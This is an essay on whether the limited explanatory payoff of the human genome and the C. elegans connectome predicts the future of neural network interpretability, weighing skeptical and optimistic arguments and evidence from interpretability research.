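# How far biology's experience with genomes and connectomes predicts the future of neural network interpretability

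## Complete parts lists in biology and in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the outline of the calculation, and an automatic training procedure sets the numbers in it, of which a large network has billions. Nobody picks these numbers individually, so nobody knows in advance what they do together. But anyone who has the network's file can read them all, and so has a complete parts list, which is an inventory of the system's components and connections without an account of how they work together.

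Biologists have worked with parts lists of their own for decades. The two best known are the human genome and the wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists expected much from both, but neither list by itself let them predict or explain how the organism works. Whether interpretability researchers should expect the same depends on why the lists were not enough.

### The genome and the worm

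The human genome is the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA. The Human Genome Project, a public consortium, worked on it from 1990 to 2003 and reported 2.85 billion letters and between 20,000 and 25,000 genes that code for proteins, according to *Genomics and multiomics in the age of precision medicine*. The sequence covered only perhaps 85 to 90 per cent of the genome, and a later consortium resolved the last 8 per cent and added 1,956 predicted genes, according to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*.

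Before the human genome sequence was finished, President Bill Clinton (2000) predicted in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", though he conceded that scientists still had to identify every gene and discover its function. Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, found that people who made such promises in Britain later scaled them back. Genetic studies of common diseases mostly turned up variants with small effects, and the benefits to patients have so far been modest or confined to fairly small groups.

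Biologists are also still working out what the genes do. When the first drafts of the genome appeared in 2001, researchers could name or predict some function for 40 to 58 per cent of the protein-coding genes. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, raised the figure to 82 per cent of 20,851 genes, largely by inferring functions from related genes in other species. For roughly 30 per cent of genes, they could still describe at most one of three aspects of function: what the protein does chemically, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it serves.

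The worm's list is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses where they pass signals to one another. Emmons (2015) tells its history in *The beginning of connectomics*. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm in the 1960s because it was small enough to map in full under an electron microscope. His group traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and the job took fifteen years. The map they published in 1986 lists 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. The map was incomplete, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord.

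Brenner wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system creates behaviour. He planned to combine a wiring diagram with the study of mutants, because he did not think the diagram alone would be enough. This worked well for some behaviours. His colleagues Martin Chalfie and John Sulston used the diagram to trace the circuit for light touch, in which receptors in the head feed the neurons for backing up and receptors in the tail feed those for moving forward. When they killed the receptors with a laser, the worm no longer responded to the stroke of an eyebrow hair. No such clear circuits appeared in the head, where the circuits for most behaviour lie. The neurons there are so heavily cross-connected that a few steps lead from any one of them to nearly any other.

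Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon as saying that the worm connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, told the magazine that she and her colleagues consult the wiring diagrams for every experiment and start their hypotheses from them. Both can be right, because Movshon's criticism is of the connectome alone, and he granted that people had built many elegant experiments on it. The parts-list precedent is therefore limited to the experience that the genome and the worm connectome did not by themselves yield prediction or explanation.

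### Weights, activations, features and circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and found a unit that detects cars. The unit responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part.

Suppose, much more simply than in the real network, that the car unit receives only two numbers. One comes from a wheel unit and the other from a window unit, and each is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not. The car unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, subtracts a threshold and replaces anything negative by zero. With both weights and the threshold at 1, the rule is:

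car = max(0, 1 × wheels + 1 × windows − 1)

A photograph of a car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A bicycle (wheels but no windows) and a house (windows but no wheels) both give 0.

A weight is a number learned in training that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and it stays fixed across photographs. An activation is the value a unit takes on a particular input, so it can change from one photograph to the next. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a car here". In the example a single unit represents this feature, but in general a feature corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units. The three units and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected features or units that carries out an identifiable computation.

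Olah and colleagues also propose a test for whether someone understands a circuit: whether they can predict what happens when the weights change. This is easy for the toy circuit. If the threshold is lowered to 0, the unit also responds to bicycles and houses. If the window weight is set to 0 instead, the unit responds to nothing, not even cars. But a real car unit has many more inputs, including some with small weights whose importance is uncertain.

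A neural network can store more features than it has dimensions (roughly, more features than units). In this arrangement, called superposition, features overlap and single neurons respond to several of them. In InceptionV1, the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have the same ingredients in far larger numbers, with text in place of photographs.

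### Simulating, explaining and controlling

People who argue about whether anyone understands a worm or a neural network often mean different things by "understand". They may mean simulating, explaining or controlling it. Simulating a system means reproducing what it would do given any input. Explaining it means giving an account of why it behaves as it does, brief enough for a person to hold in mind and use. Controlling it means deliberately changing its behaviour in the intended way without causing a string of other changes. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) cites a finer list of four measurable criteria: predicting a phenomenon, achieving objectives with regard to it, explaining it and re-creating it. Prediction and re-creation can both count as simulation when comparing networks with organisms.

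In practice, one of these achievements is possible without the others. A cochlear implant imitates the inputs and outputs of a part of the ear that no longer works. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats such imitation as perhaps the simplest kind of reverse engineering, well short of understanding. Conversely, the drug Gleevec, which regulators approved in 2001, targets the faulty gene product responsible for one form of leukaemia. Its makers gained a good deal of control over the disease without being able to simulate a blood cell.

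Anyone who has a trained network can simulate it perfectly, because the copy they run is the network itself. Up to rounding errors, it gives the same activations and output every time it processes the same input. Biologists have nothing like this. Researchers do simulate the fruit fly's brain from its published wiring, but Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes* how much the modellers have to fill in themselves. The modellers infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from a predicted chemical transmitter, and they scale its strength from a count of synapses, although the true relation is probably not linear.

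Interpretability researchers start with what biologists have yet to achieve, a complete description of a system that they can also simulate, but it has explained less than one might have hoped. Lillicrap and Kording note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that its owner can compute any aspect of what happens inside it. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how the processing worked. Part of the problem is that each simulation covers only one input. Running a language model on a question shows what it does with that question, but not what it would do with the countless questions nobody has tried.

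The dispute is therefore about explanation and control. The first question about explanation is whether a short account exists at all. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines structure as compressibility, meaning that the process generating a system's behaviour can be written in fewer bits than the observations themselves. A network that handles new inputs well must have learned regularities in its training data, and on this view it develops internal structure as it learns them. Similarly, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that networks and brains should both have some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value. Lillicrap and Kording were less sure, and allowed that the brain may have no compact description under any realistic assumption.

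A description of a network can be much shorter than the full parts list and still be too long for a person to use. Compressing a model with a hundred billion weights a thousandfold, for example, leaves a hundred million numbers. A short description can also leave the computation unexplained. The recipe for training a network is short if the data is left out, but it does not explain why the trained network gave a particular answer. Interpretability needs an account that is both short and about the computation. Such accounts exist on a small scale. After studying the units in InceptionV1 that detect curves, Olah and colleagues used their understanding to set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, but the result covers one family of units in one image network.

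A researcher can overwrite any weight in a network within seconds, but it is hard to know which weights to overwrite for a given effect. Further training can change what a network does without its owners knowing how. This may look the same from outside as control based on an explanation of the network, but without the explanation it is harder to tell what else has changed.

### What researchers can read, record and change

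The systems differ widely in the access they allow. Biologists finished full maps of the central nervous system of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* nearly forty years after the worm's, and these maps contain about 400 times as many neurons. But Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) remark in *Visualizing Weights* that a connectome shows only which weights are not zero, whereas people who study artificial networks already have the weights themselves.

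| | Worm | Fruit fly | Human genome | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts are known? | All 302 neurons and nearly all synapses | All neurons (fewer than 200,000) and their synapses, in a few individuals | Nearly every letter; 20,851 protein-coding genes, about 82% with some known function | Every weight |
| Are connection strengths known? | No; the size of a synapse is a stand-in, and micrographs do not show whether it excites or inhibits | No; synapse counts are a stand-in, and researchers predict the sign | No; the sequence is not a list of how strongly genes affect one another | Yes, exactly, with their sign |
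| Can all activity be recorded? | In part, with fluorescent sensors in living animals | No; recordings usually sample a small fraction of the cells | No; measurements cover chosen tissues and moments | Yes, every activation on any input |
| Can single parts be changed? | Single neurons, with lasers or light; single synapses not at scale | Cell types and sometimes single neurons; single synapses not at scale | Single genes, in cultured cells and in animals | Any weight or activation |
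| Can it be grown again under altered conditions? | Yes, in 3½ days, with the same set of cells | Yes, by breeding, but every new map destroys a brain | Not in people; cultured cells and mice stand in | Yes, by retraining, at a cost that rises with size |
| Main source | Emmons | Kyllmann and Keesey | Feuermann and colleagues | Voss and colleagues, on networks in general |

The language model's column looks very favourable, but it applies only to people who have the model's weights, which excludes customers who use the model through a company's website. Also, few organisations can afford to retrain one of the largest models even once.

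A less obvious difference is in what counts as a part. Biologists can see a worm neuron, name it and find it again in the next worm. A weight is more like a letter of DNA. Genome researchers had to go from letters to genes and from genes to functions, as Clinton acknowledged on the day of the celebration. Interpretability researchers have to go from weights to features, which they must find for themselves, and from features to circuits. Voss and colleagues compare the task with reverse engineering a large compiled program, which contains all the instructions but not the variable names. Researchers can easily observe every weight and activation, but it is hard to determine what the values represent.

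The biological record can be read in two ways. One is that biologists were held back by what the connectome leaves out. Kyllmann and Keesey, who call the connectome necessary but rarely sufficient, list much that it lacks: true connection strengths, reliable signs, much of the electrical coupling between cells, and the chemical state that can make the same wiring compute different things. A neural network researcher already has the strengths and signs, and the network has no hidden chemistry. If this reading is right, interpretability begins with about as complete a description as connectomics researchers hope to obtain.

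Biology may have fallen short because information was missing, or because complete information is not an explanation. The worm and the genome cannot settle this on their own, since in both cases the information and the explanation were missing at the same time. Lillicrap and Kording described a neural network about which we have complete information but still don't understand how it works. Their example is weaker evidence than it looks that complete information is not enough, because hardly anyone had tried to work out an explanation. Two years later, Voss and colleagues still found it quite uncommon for researchers to look at any weights beyond a network's first layer.

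## The case that interpretability will repeat biology's disappointments

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that a trained network may have no description short enough for one person to pass on to another, however hard anyone looks for one. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a similar case about today's much larger language models, and add that years of interpretability work have produced almost nothing of use. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) had already argued in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* that his colleagues could list and break every part of a cell without learning how it works, because they had no exact language for describing it.

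None of them sets out the whole argument, but together their claims make one:

1. A person understands a system only if they have an account of it that is short enough to hold in mind and use.
2. A parts list is not such an account, and researchers do not get one by cataloguing the parts and breaking them one at a time.
3. A network that copes with a complicated world has to store much of that world's detail, so any short account of the network leaves most of the detail out.
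4. The detail matters, because the network's behaviour in unusual situations depends on it.

If all four hold, complete information was never going to be enough, and interpretability researchers should expect to end up where the biologists did.

### Why a short account may not exist

Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and attempts to explain good play in books have largely failed. They think this is because the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest. A network that plays Go well must contain those remaining rules in some form.

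They argue that Go has no short summary partly because the number of possible games is enormous, but that can't be the whole reason. Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, can have arbitrarily many possible games, yet a player can use a single arithmetic rule to win whenever winning is possible. Go may have no short summary, but nobody has proved this.

The argument is more convincing for networks that deal with the everyday world. Lillicrap and Kording use the example of balloons. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a person or a network has to learn each one from experience. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and apparently more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

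As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such networks have millions of weights, or adjustable numbers, and engineers could not readily get them below about 100,000. Nobody could understand the shrunken versions either. These results reflect the compression methods of 2019 as well as the networks, since failing to find a shorter description does not prove that none exists. Lillicrap and Kording also point to a possible exception.

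The training recipe (the architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces) does fit into a few pages, with a pointer to the data. Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to brains, which also learn by changing their connections. The learned connections may be as hard to summarise as a network's weights, but the amount of inherited information is limited. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, and much of that is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

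Lillicrap and Kording also consider the hope that brains have a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which let physicists predict a good deal about the gas even though they cannot list the state of every atom. They doubt it, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of events since the animal's birth.

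This explanation of biology's troubles does not fit the worm well. The worm has only about 5,000 chemical synapses, compared with 100,000 parameters in a shrunken image network, so a mass of learned detail can hardly be why its wiring diagram explained so little.

Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the idea to language models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take up a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

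This argument rules out a paragraph that could do the model's job, but most explanations don't have to do that. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a phone book, even though nobody can summarise the entries. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) sketches such an explanation of how language models recall facts. Given "the capital of France", the model boosts everything it associates with France and everything it associates with capitals, combines the two, and outputs the strongest candidate, Paris. If the sketch is correct, the same few steps cover many facts without listing any. Lillicrap and Kording want to communicate a working model from which someone could rebuild the ability, which would also require the stored facts.

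### What cataloguing and breaking parts can reveal

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and noticed that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. By 2002 there were over 23,000 publications on a single tumour-suppressing protein, p53, yet its function had become more mysterious. To find out whether the field's method was at fault, he imagined biologists applying it to something that other people already understood, a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

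In Yuri Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists get a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire without which the music stops, and the wire leads to a long metal object that the field names the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds a graphite object that also seems essential, and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. These findings are all true, but they don't explain how a radio turns radio waves into sound.

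In the end the biologists have a complete catalogue of the parts, their connections and the effects of removing each one. With it they can repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the damage is visible. The catalogue doesn't help when several adjustable components are out of tune, because their appearance and connections haven't changed. An engineer could fix both faults. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw proteins with arrows between them, while engineers draw circuits in standard symbols with quantities attached, so they can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do.

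The tuning problem does not carry over directly to neural networks, because the weights are the settings and researchers already have them. But interpretability lacks an agreed language for features and circuits, the level above the weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) offers a formal foundation in which shorter explanations count as better, but it deals with how to divide a network into pieces and leaves describing the pieces and checking the descriptions for later.

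Lazebnik rejected the excuse that cells are simply too complex to understand, so his argument also counts against people who say this about networks. The inside of a radio would overwhelm an average biologist but make sense to an engineer, so he regarded complexity as partly a measure of how little one understands. His analogy is imperfect, however, because engineers designed the radio and drew its circuit diagram before it was built. Nobody designed a cell or chose a network's weights, so there may be no diagram to recover.

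Vilas and colleagues accept the comparison with biology and repeat another neuroscientist's verdict that efforts to map the brain in full detail "overpromised and underdelivered". They say this happened because a neural circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function, and because researchers who claim to start from the parts without a theory still make assumptions about which parts to study. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits take part in speech, for example, but understood them better only after forming hypotheses about the steps of the computation. Vilas and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers should work down from behaviour as well as up from components, which is a reason to change how people do interpretability rather than to give it up.

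### The evidence from interpretability so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and give five examples, two of them mainly from image networks. Feature visualisation tries to find out what excites each neuron, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, but in a 2020 test they barely changed when the experimenters set layers of the network to random values. That result is damaging for saliency maps, but Vilas and colleagues treat such methods, which trace a decision to parts of the input, as separate from the study of inner mechanisms.

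In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. So a convincing pattern in one collection is poor evidence of what a neuron means.

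Hendrycks and Hiscott report this correctly, but they leave out that Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence of directions with a consistent meaning and recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

The essay is less exact about work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found 45 components that accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the answer. When they copied the activations of these components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the components "a group of neurons", but 32 were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 13 were whole layers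 of neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also write that performance declined when the format of the task "changed just slightly". Lieberum and colleagues tried several changes. Changing the punctuation between the answers or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference, but replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters did. The decline was in a simplified version of the most important heads, which had worked as well as the originals on the normal labels but recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of how well the model predicts the right letter) on the random ones. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the existing methods for locating components scale to a large model, but that their account of what the heads compute is partial.

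The last example is the strongest. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team put fundamental research on the method aside "for the moment". The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay opens with the broader claim that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines matched the method on several tasks, though it did not rule out that the method helps elsewhere. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*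 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the method recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

"Roughly nonexistent" is still too strong. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists model improvements that came out of interpretability, including new architectures inspired by the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. But Potts, who defends the field, concedes that he has no success story in safety, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott care about most. The record they cite therefore supports the claim that the methods available by 2025 had done little for safety. It doesn't show whether the methods were poor or no short explanation existed to be found.

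### Whole networks and single behaviours

The account of Chinchilla's most important heads is short. They pick out the label whose position in the list matches that of the right answer, and copy it to the output. This can be roughly true even if the model as a whole has no short description, and interpretability researchers usually claim no more. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says the field's key assumption is that a simpler algorithm, run by a small part of the network, can explain a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. That definition doesn't require the knowledge to fit into a paragraph, although predicting behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", in its words, is demanding in another way.

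The critics accept that some behaviours have short accounts. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and think a simplified model of eye movements could be useful in practice. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its core features. They object that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie. For example, Lieberum and colleagues expect the details missing from their account of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions to matter for odd inputs, such as a question whose answers are labelled 1, 2, C and D.

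Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that divide-and-conquer explanations don't provide this, though they see mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. A collection of short accounts does fail to explain the whole system, because nobody can tell from the collection what it leaves out.

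But the objection also applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer and that Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is the right level of analysis because models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They may be right, but a pattern that stands for honesty is also a drastic simplification of the model and could fail in unusual cases for the same reason.

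### What would change the critics' minds

Lillicrap and Kording set the most specific standard. They would accept an intermediate language in which programmers could "directly construct powerful neural networks for image recognition or playing Go" without training them. Olah and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand. Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that researchers look for a proof that understanding a trained network is impossible, and they allow that brains might be easier to understand than networks if the brains are strongly modular, nearly linear or very noisy.

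Lazebnik hoped that biology students would one day learn a formal language as engineers do, and his test was whether the people who had it could repair the radio. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the attention interpretability receives should be "helped or harmed by its track record", but they do not name a result that would count in its favour. Judging by their objections, a good candidate would be an explanation that correctly predicted a large model's failures in unusual situations before anyone had seen them, and did so better than simpler methods.

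## The case that interpretability will do better than biology

Optimists have two arguments, which are easy to confuse but disagree about how well biology has done. The first is that people who study neural networks can observe and change far more than biologists can, so they may succeed where biologists got stuck. The second is that biologists learned to intervene in organisms that had once looked hopelessly complicated, so interpretability researchers can expect to do as well.

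### Six advantages over neuroscience

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021), Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He takes nearly all his examples from image networks.

1. Researchers can record how every neuron responds to as many inputs as they like, often millions, without noise. If they need more recordings, they can go back to exactly the same neurons.
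2. They have the exact weights, which even a finished connectome would lack.
3. Many neurons share the same weights, which leaves far fewer different neurons to study.
4. Researchers can build an input from scratch that strongly excites a chosen neuron, and so find out what it responds to.
5. They can switch neurons off, force them on or edit single weights. By 2021 one group had already removed trees from computer-generated pictures by silencing the right neurons.
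6. They can all study the same network.

Olah points out that after decades of work, neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain, and concludes that anyone who hopes for faster progress on networks should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

A researcher who has a language model's file can record all of its activity, see its exact weights and intervene on it freely, just as with an image network. That access doesn't settle whether anyone can interpret the weights when features overlap, or how much researchers have learned from the interventions. The other three advantages have weakened.

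### Shared weights, optimised inputs and a common specimen

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. A neuron that detects curves in the top left corner has a copy with the same weights at every other position, and a researcher who understands one understands them all. Olah estimates that this sharing, called weight-tying, often cuts the number of different neurons in the early layers of such networks by a factor of 10,000 or more. Even on a generous definition of early vision, he counts about 1,000 neurons in InceptionV1, so a small team can look at them one by one. V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, has about 150 million neurons.

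Language models also reuse their weights, applying the same neurons at every position in a text, but they still have far more distinct neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) covers seven language models. The smallest had about 12,000 neurons, and the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, had about 524,000. At an hour per neuron, one person would need about six months of working days to study 1,000 neurons and more than 250 years to study 524,000. The best models of the time were more than ten times larger than the largest of these seven.

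Having few neurons to study probably never helped much by itself. The worm C. elegans has far fewer neurons than InceptionV1, yet biologists still can't explain most of what those neurons do together. Olah could manage 1,000 neurons because he could also record, read and edit every one of them.

Olah used feature visualisation, which means building inputs from scratch, to address a problem that he assumes neuroscientists share. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs may be detecting a dog's head, only an ear, or something that often appears in the background. To find out, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the neuron fires a little more. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture suggests what the neuron detects, such as a whole head or only an eye. Olah's one caveat concerns regularisation,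 the constraints that researchers add to make the pictures look natural.

The method turned out to need more caveats than that. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits into networks that made the visualisations show arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the network processed photographs. Normal networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, but the team also found that normal networks process the synthetic pictures very differently from photographs, and proved that the method is reliable only for an extremely small set of functions. Olah's causal claim still holds, because the content of the picture did make the neuron fire. But the picture is weaker evidence than he hoped of what makes the neuron fire on photographs, which is what researchers usually want to know.

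Feature visualisation also suits images better than text, because it relies on adjusting the input gradually, which is not possible with words. People who study language models therefore often collect the passages of real text that activate a neuron most strongly, and lose the causal evidence that made the method attractive. These passages can also give a false impression of what the neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 20 places where one neuron was most active, and 16 of them were in German words beginning with "Schönhe", even though the neuron responds to a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in BERT.

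Studying the same network helped researchers build on one another's work. Olah and his collaborators knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of "canonical InceptionV1" detects cars, and they had thousands of similar reference points in the network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron in a mouse soon loses it, because probes have to come out and animals die. The difference is smaller for the worm, whose neurons researchers can identify from one animal to the next.

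Language model researchers do have shared specimens. Gurnee and colleagues used Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released publicly. EleutherAI updated the suite while Gurnee and colleagues were finishing their paper, so a neuron number in the paper may not refer to the same neuron in the later release. A bigger problem is that companies don't release the weights of many of the most capable models. Their employees can still study the same model, but outsiders can't check the findings or add to them.

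This would matter less if findings carried over from open models to closed ones. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) reports that the same features and circuits form repeatedly in different networks. Gurnee and colleagues found more mixed results within the Pythia family. Many features looked the same in small and large models, but some split into finer ones as the models grew, and others appeared more or less at random. Findings about an open model are therefore a reasonable basis for guesses about a closed one, but someone with access to the closed model would still have to test them.

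### What the worm researchers are still trying to obtain

Some neuroscientists agree with Olah about how much access matters. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that biologists could now reverse engineer the worm, but only by recording and stimulating all of its neurons.

Haspel and colleagues treat each neuron as a function that turns the activity of its inputs into an output. To work out the function, an experimenter has to observe the output and every input. The experimenter also has to stimulate one neuron and see whether another responds, because two neurons may be active together without either affecting the other. In a simple simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved predictions of the network's activity somewhat, and artificial stimulation improved them dramatically.

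For the real worm, they propose breeding animals in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that a flash would activate about two neurons in an average animal. Machines would feed the worms to a microscope, at up to 50,000 a year for a single set-up. That would be enough to try all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that they need about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (This is 250 hours, although the paper says 250 days.)

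An earlier project called OpenWorm tried to simulate the animal from published measurements. Haspel and colleagues admire it, but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". Two of them, Boyden and Kording, made the same case in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025), adding that the existing data sets on wiring, molecules and activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms. Progress has been partial. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, models based on the connectome now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm. The owner of a neural network already has everything on the list, all from the same network.

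### Whether access is enough

Haspel and colleagues define success as a "digital twin", a working model that behaves like the worm under a range of conditions, stimuli and disturbances. Interpreting the twin, for example by finding out how it makes decisions or stores memories, comes afterwards, and they expect experiments on it to make this possible. A neural network researcher has a perfect twin from the first day, so the worm programme, if it succeeds, will end about where interpretability starts. The programme supports the view that complete access is necessary, but it can't yet show that access is enough.

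Konrad Kording co-wrote both papers on the worm and *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, in which he and Lillicrap reported that complete information about a network had not made them feel they understood it. These positions are compatible, because the worm papers are mostly about simulation. But Boyden and Kording also hope that neuroscientists who know the parts of a brain and how they interact will be able to design from the bottom up, as engineers do with microchips. Neural networks give some reason to doubt this, because their developers know every part and interaction exactly but still have to train them instead of designing them, apart from small pieces such as the hand-set curve circuit.

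One explanation is that researchers haven't made full use of their access. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that linear probes are essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use on brain scans. Probes ignore the weights, so they use only part of the information available to the network's owner. Another possibility is that brains are easier to understand in ways that better access to networks doesn't make up for. *The Case for Radical Optimism About Interpretability* acknowledges that computation takes energy in the brain, which favours keeping each computation in one place, and that brain regions specialise fairly consistently.

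Five years after Olah's essay, researchers with the same access still had a long way to go. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. This is decent evidence that access doesn't produce understanding quickly, but much weaker evidence about the long run, because the field was tiny for most of that time. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within about five years.

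### The argument from biology's successes

Gurnee and colleagues make the second argument in an appendix, in response to the common worry that training gives a network no incentive to be understandable to people. They reply that natural selection gave organisms no such incentive either, but organisms have limited energy and space, and they all use DNA, RNA and proteins. These limits produce recurring patterns that biologists can learn to recognise. Networks have limits too, such as the number of weights and the operations that their architecture allows, so they should also contain recurring patterns.

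They respond similarly to discouragement about slow progress. Cells, genes and brains must have looked just as incomprehensible to the people who first studied them. Those people didn't declare them uninterpretable, and researchers built whole disciplines and learned enough to intervene in, engineer and control living systems.

Olah's *Analogies* gives an example of a recurring pattern that biologists call a toggle switch, in which two genes suppress each other, so whichever gets ahead stays ahead. In InceptionV1, units for dogs facing left and units for dogs facing right suppress each other in much the same way, over successive layers. However, many of the methods biologists use to find such patterns assume that each part connects to only a few others, which is not usually true of units in a neural network. Olah calls the whole note speculative and says he might not stand by it if he thought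 about it more.

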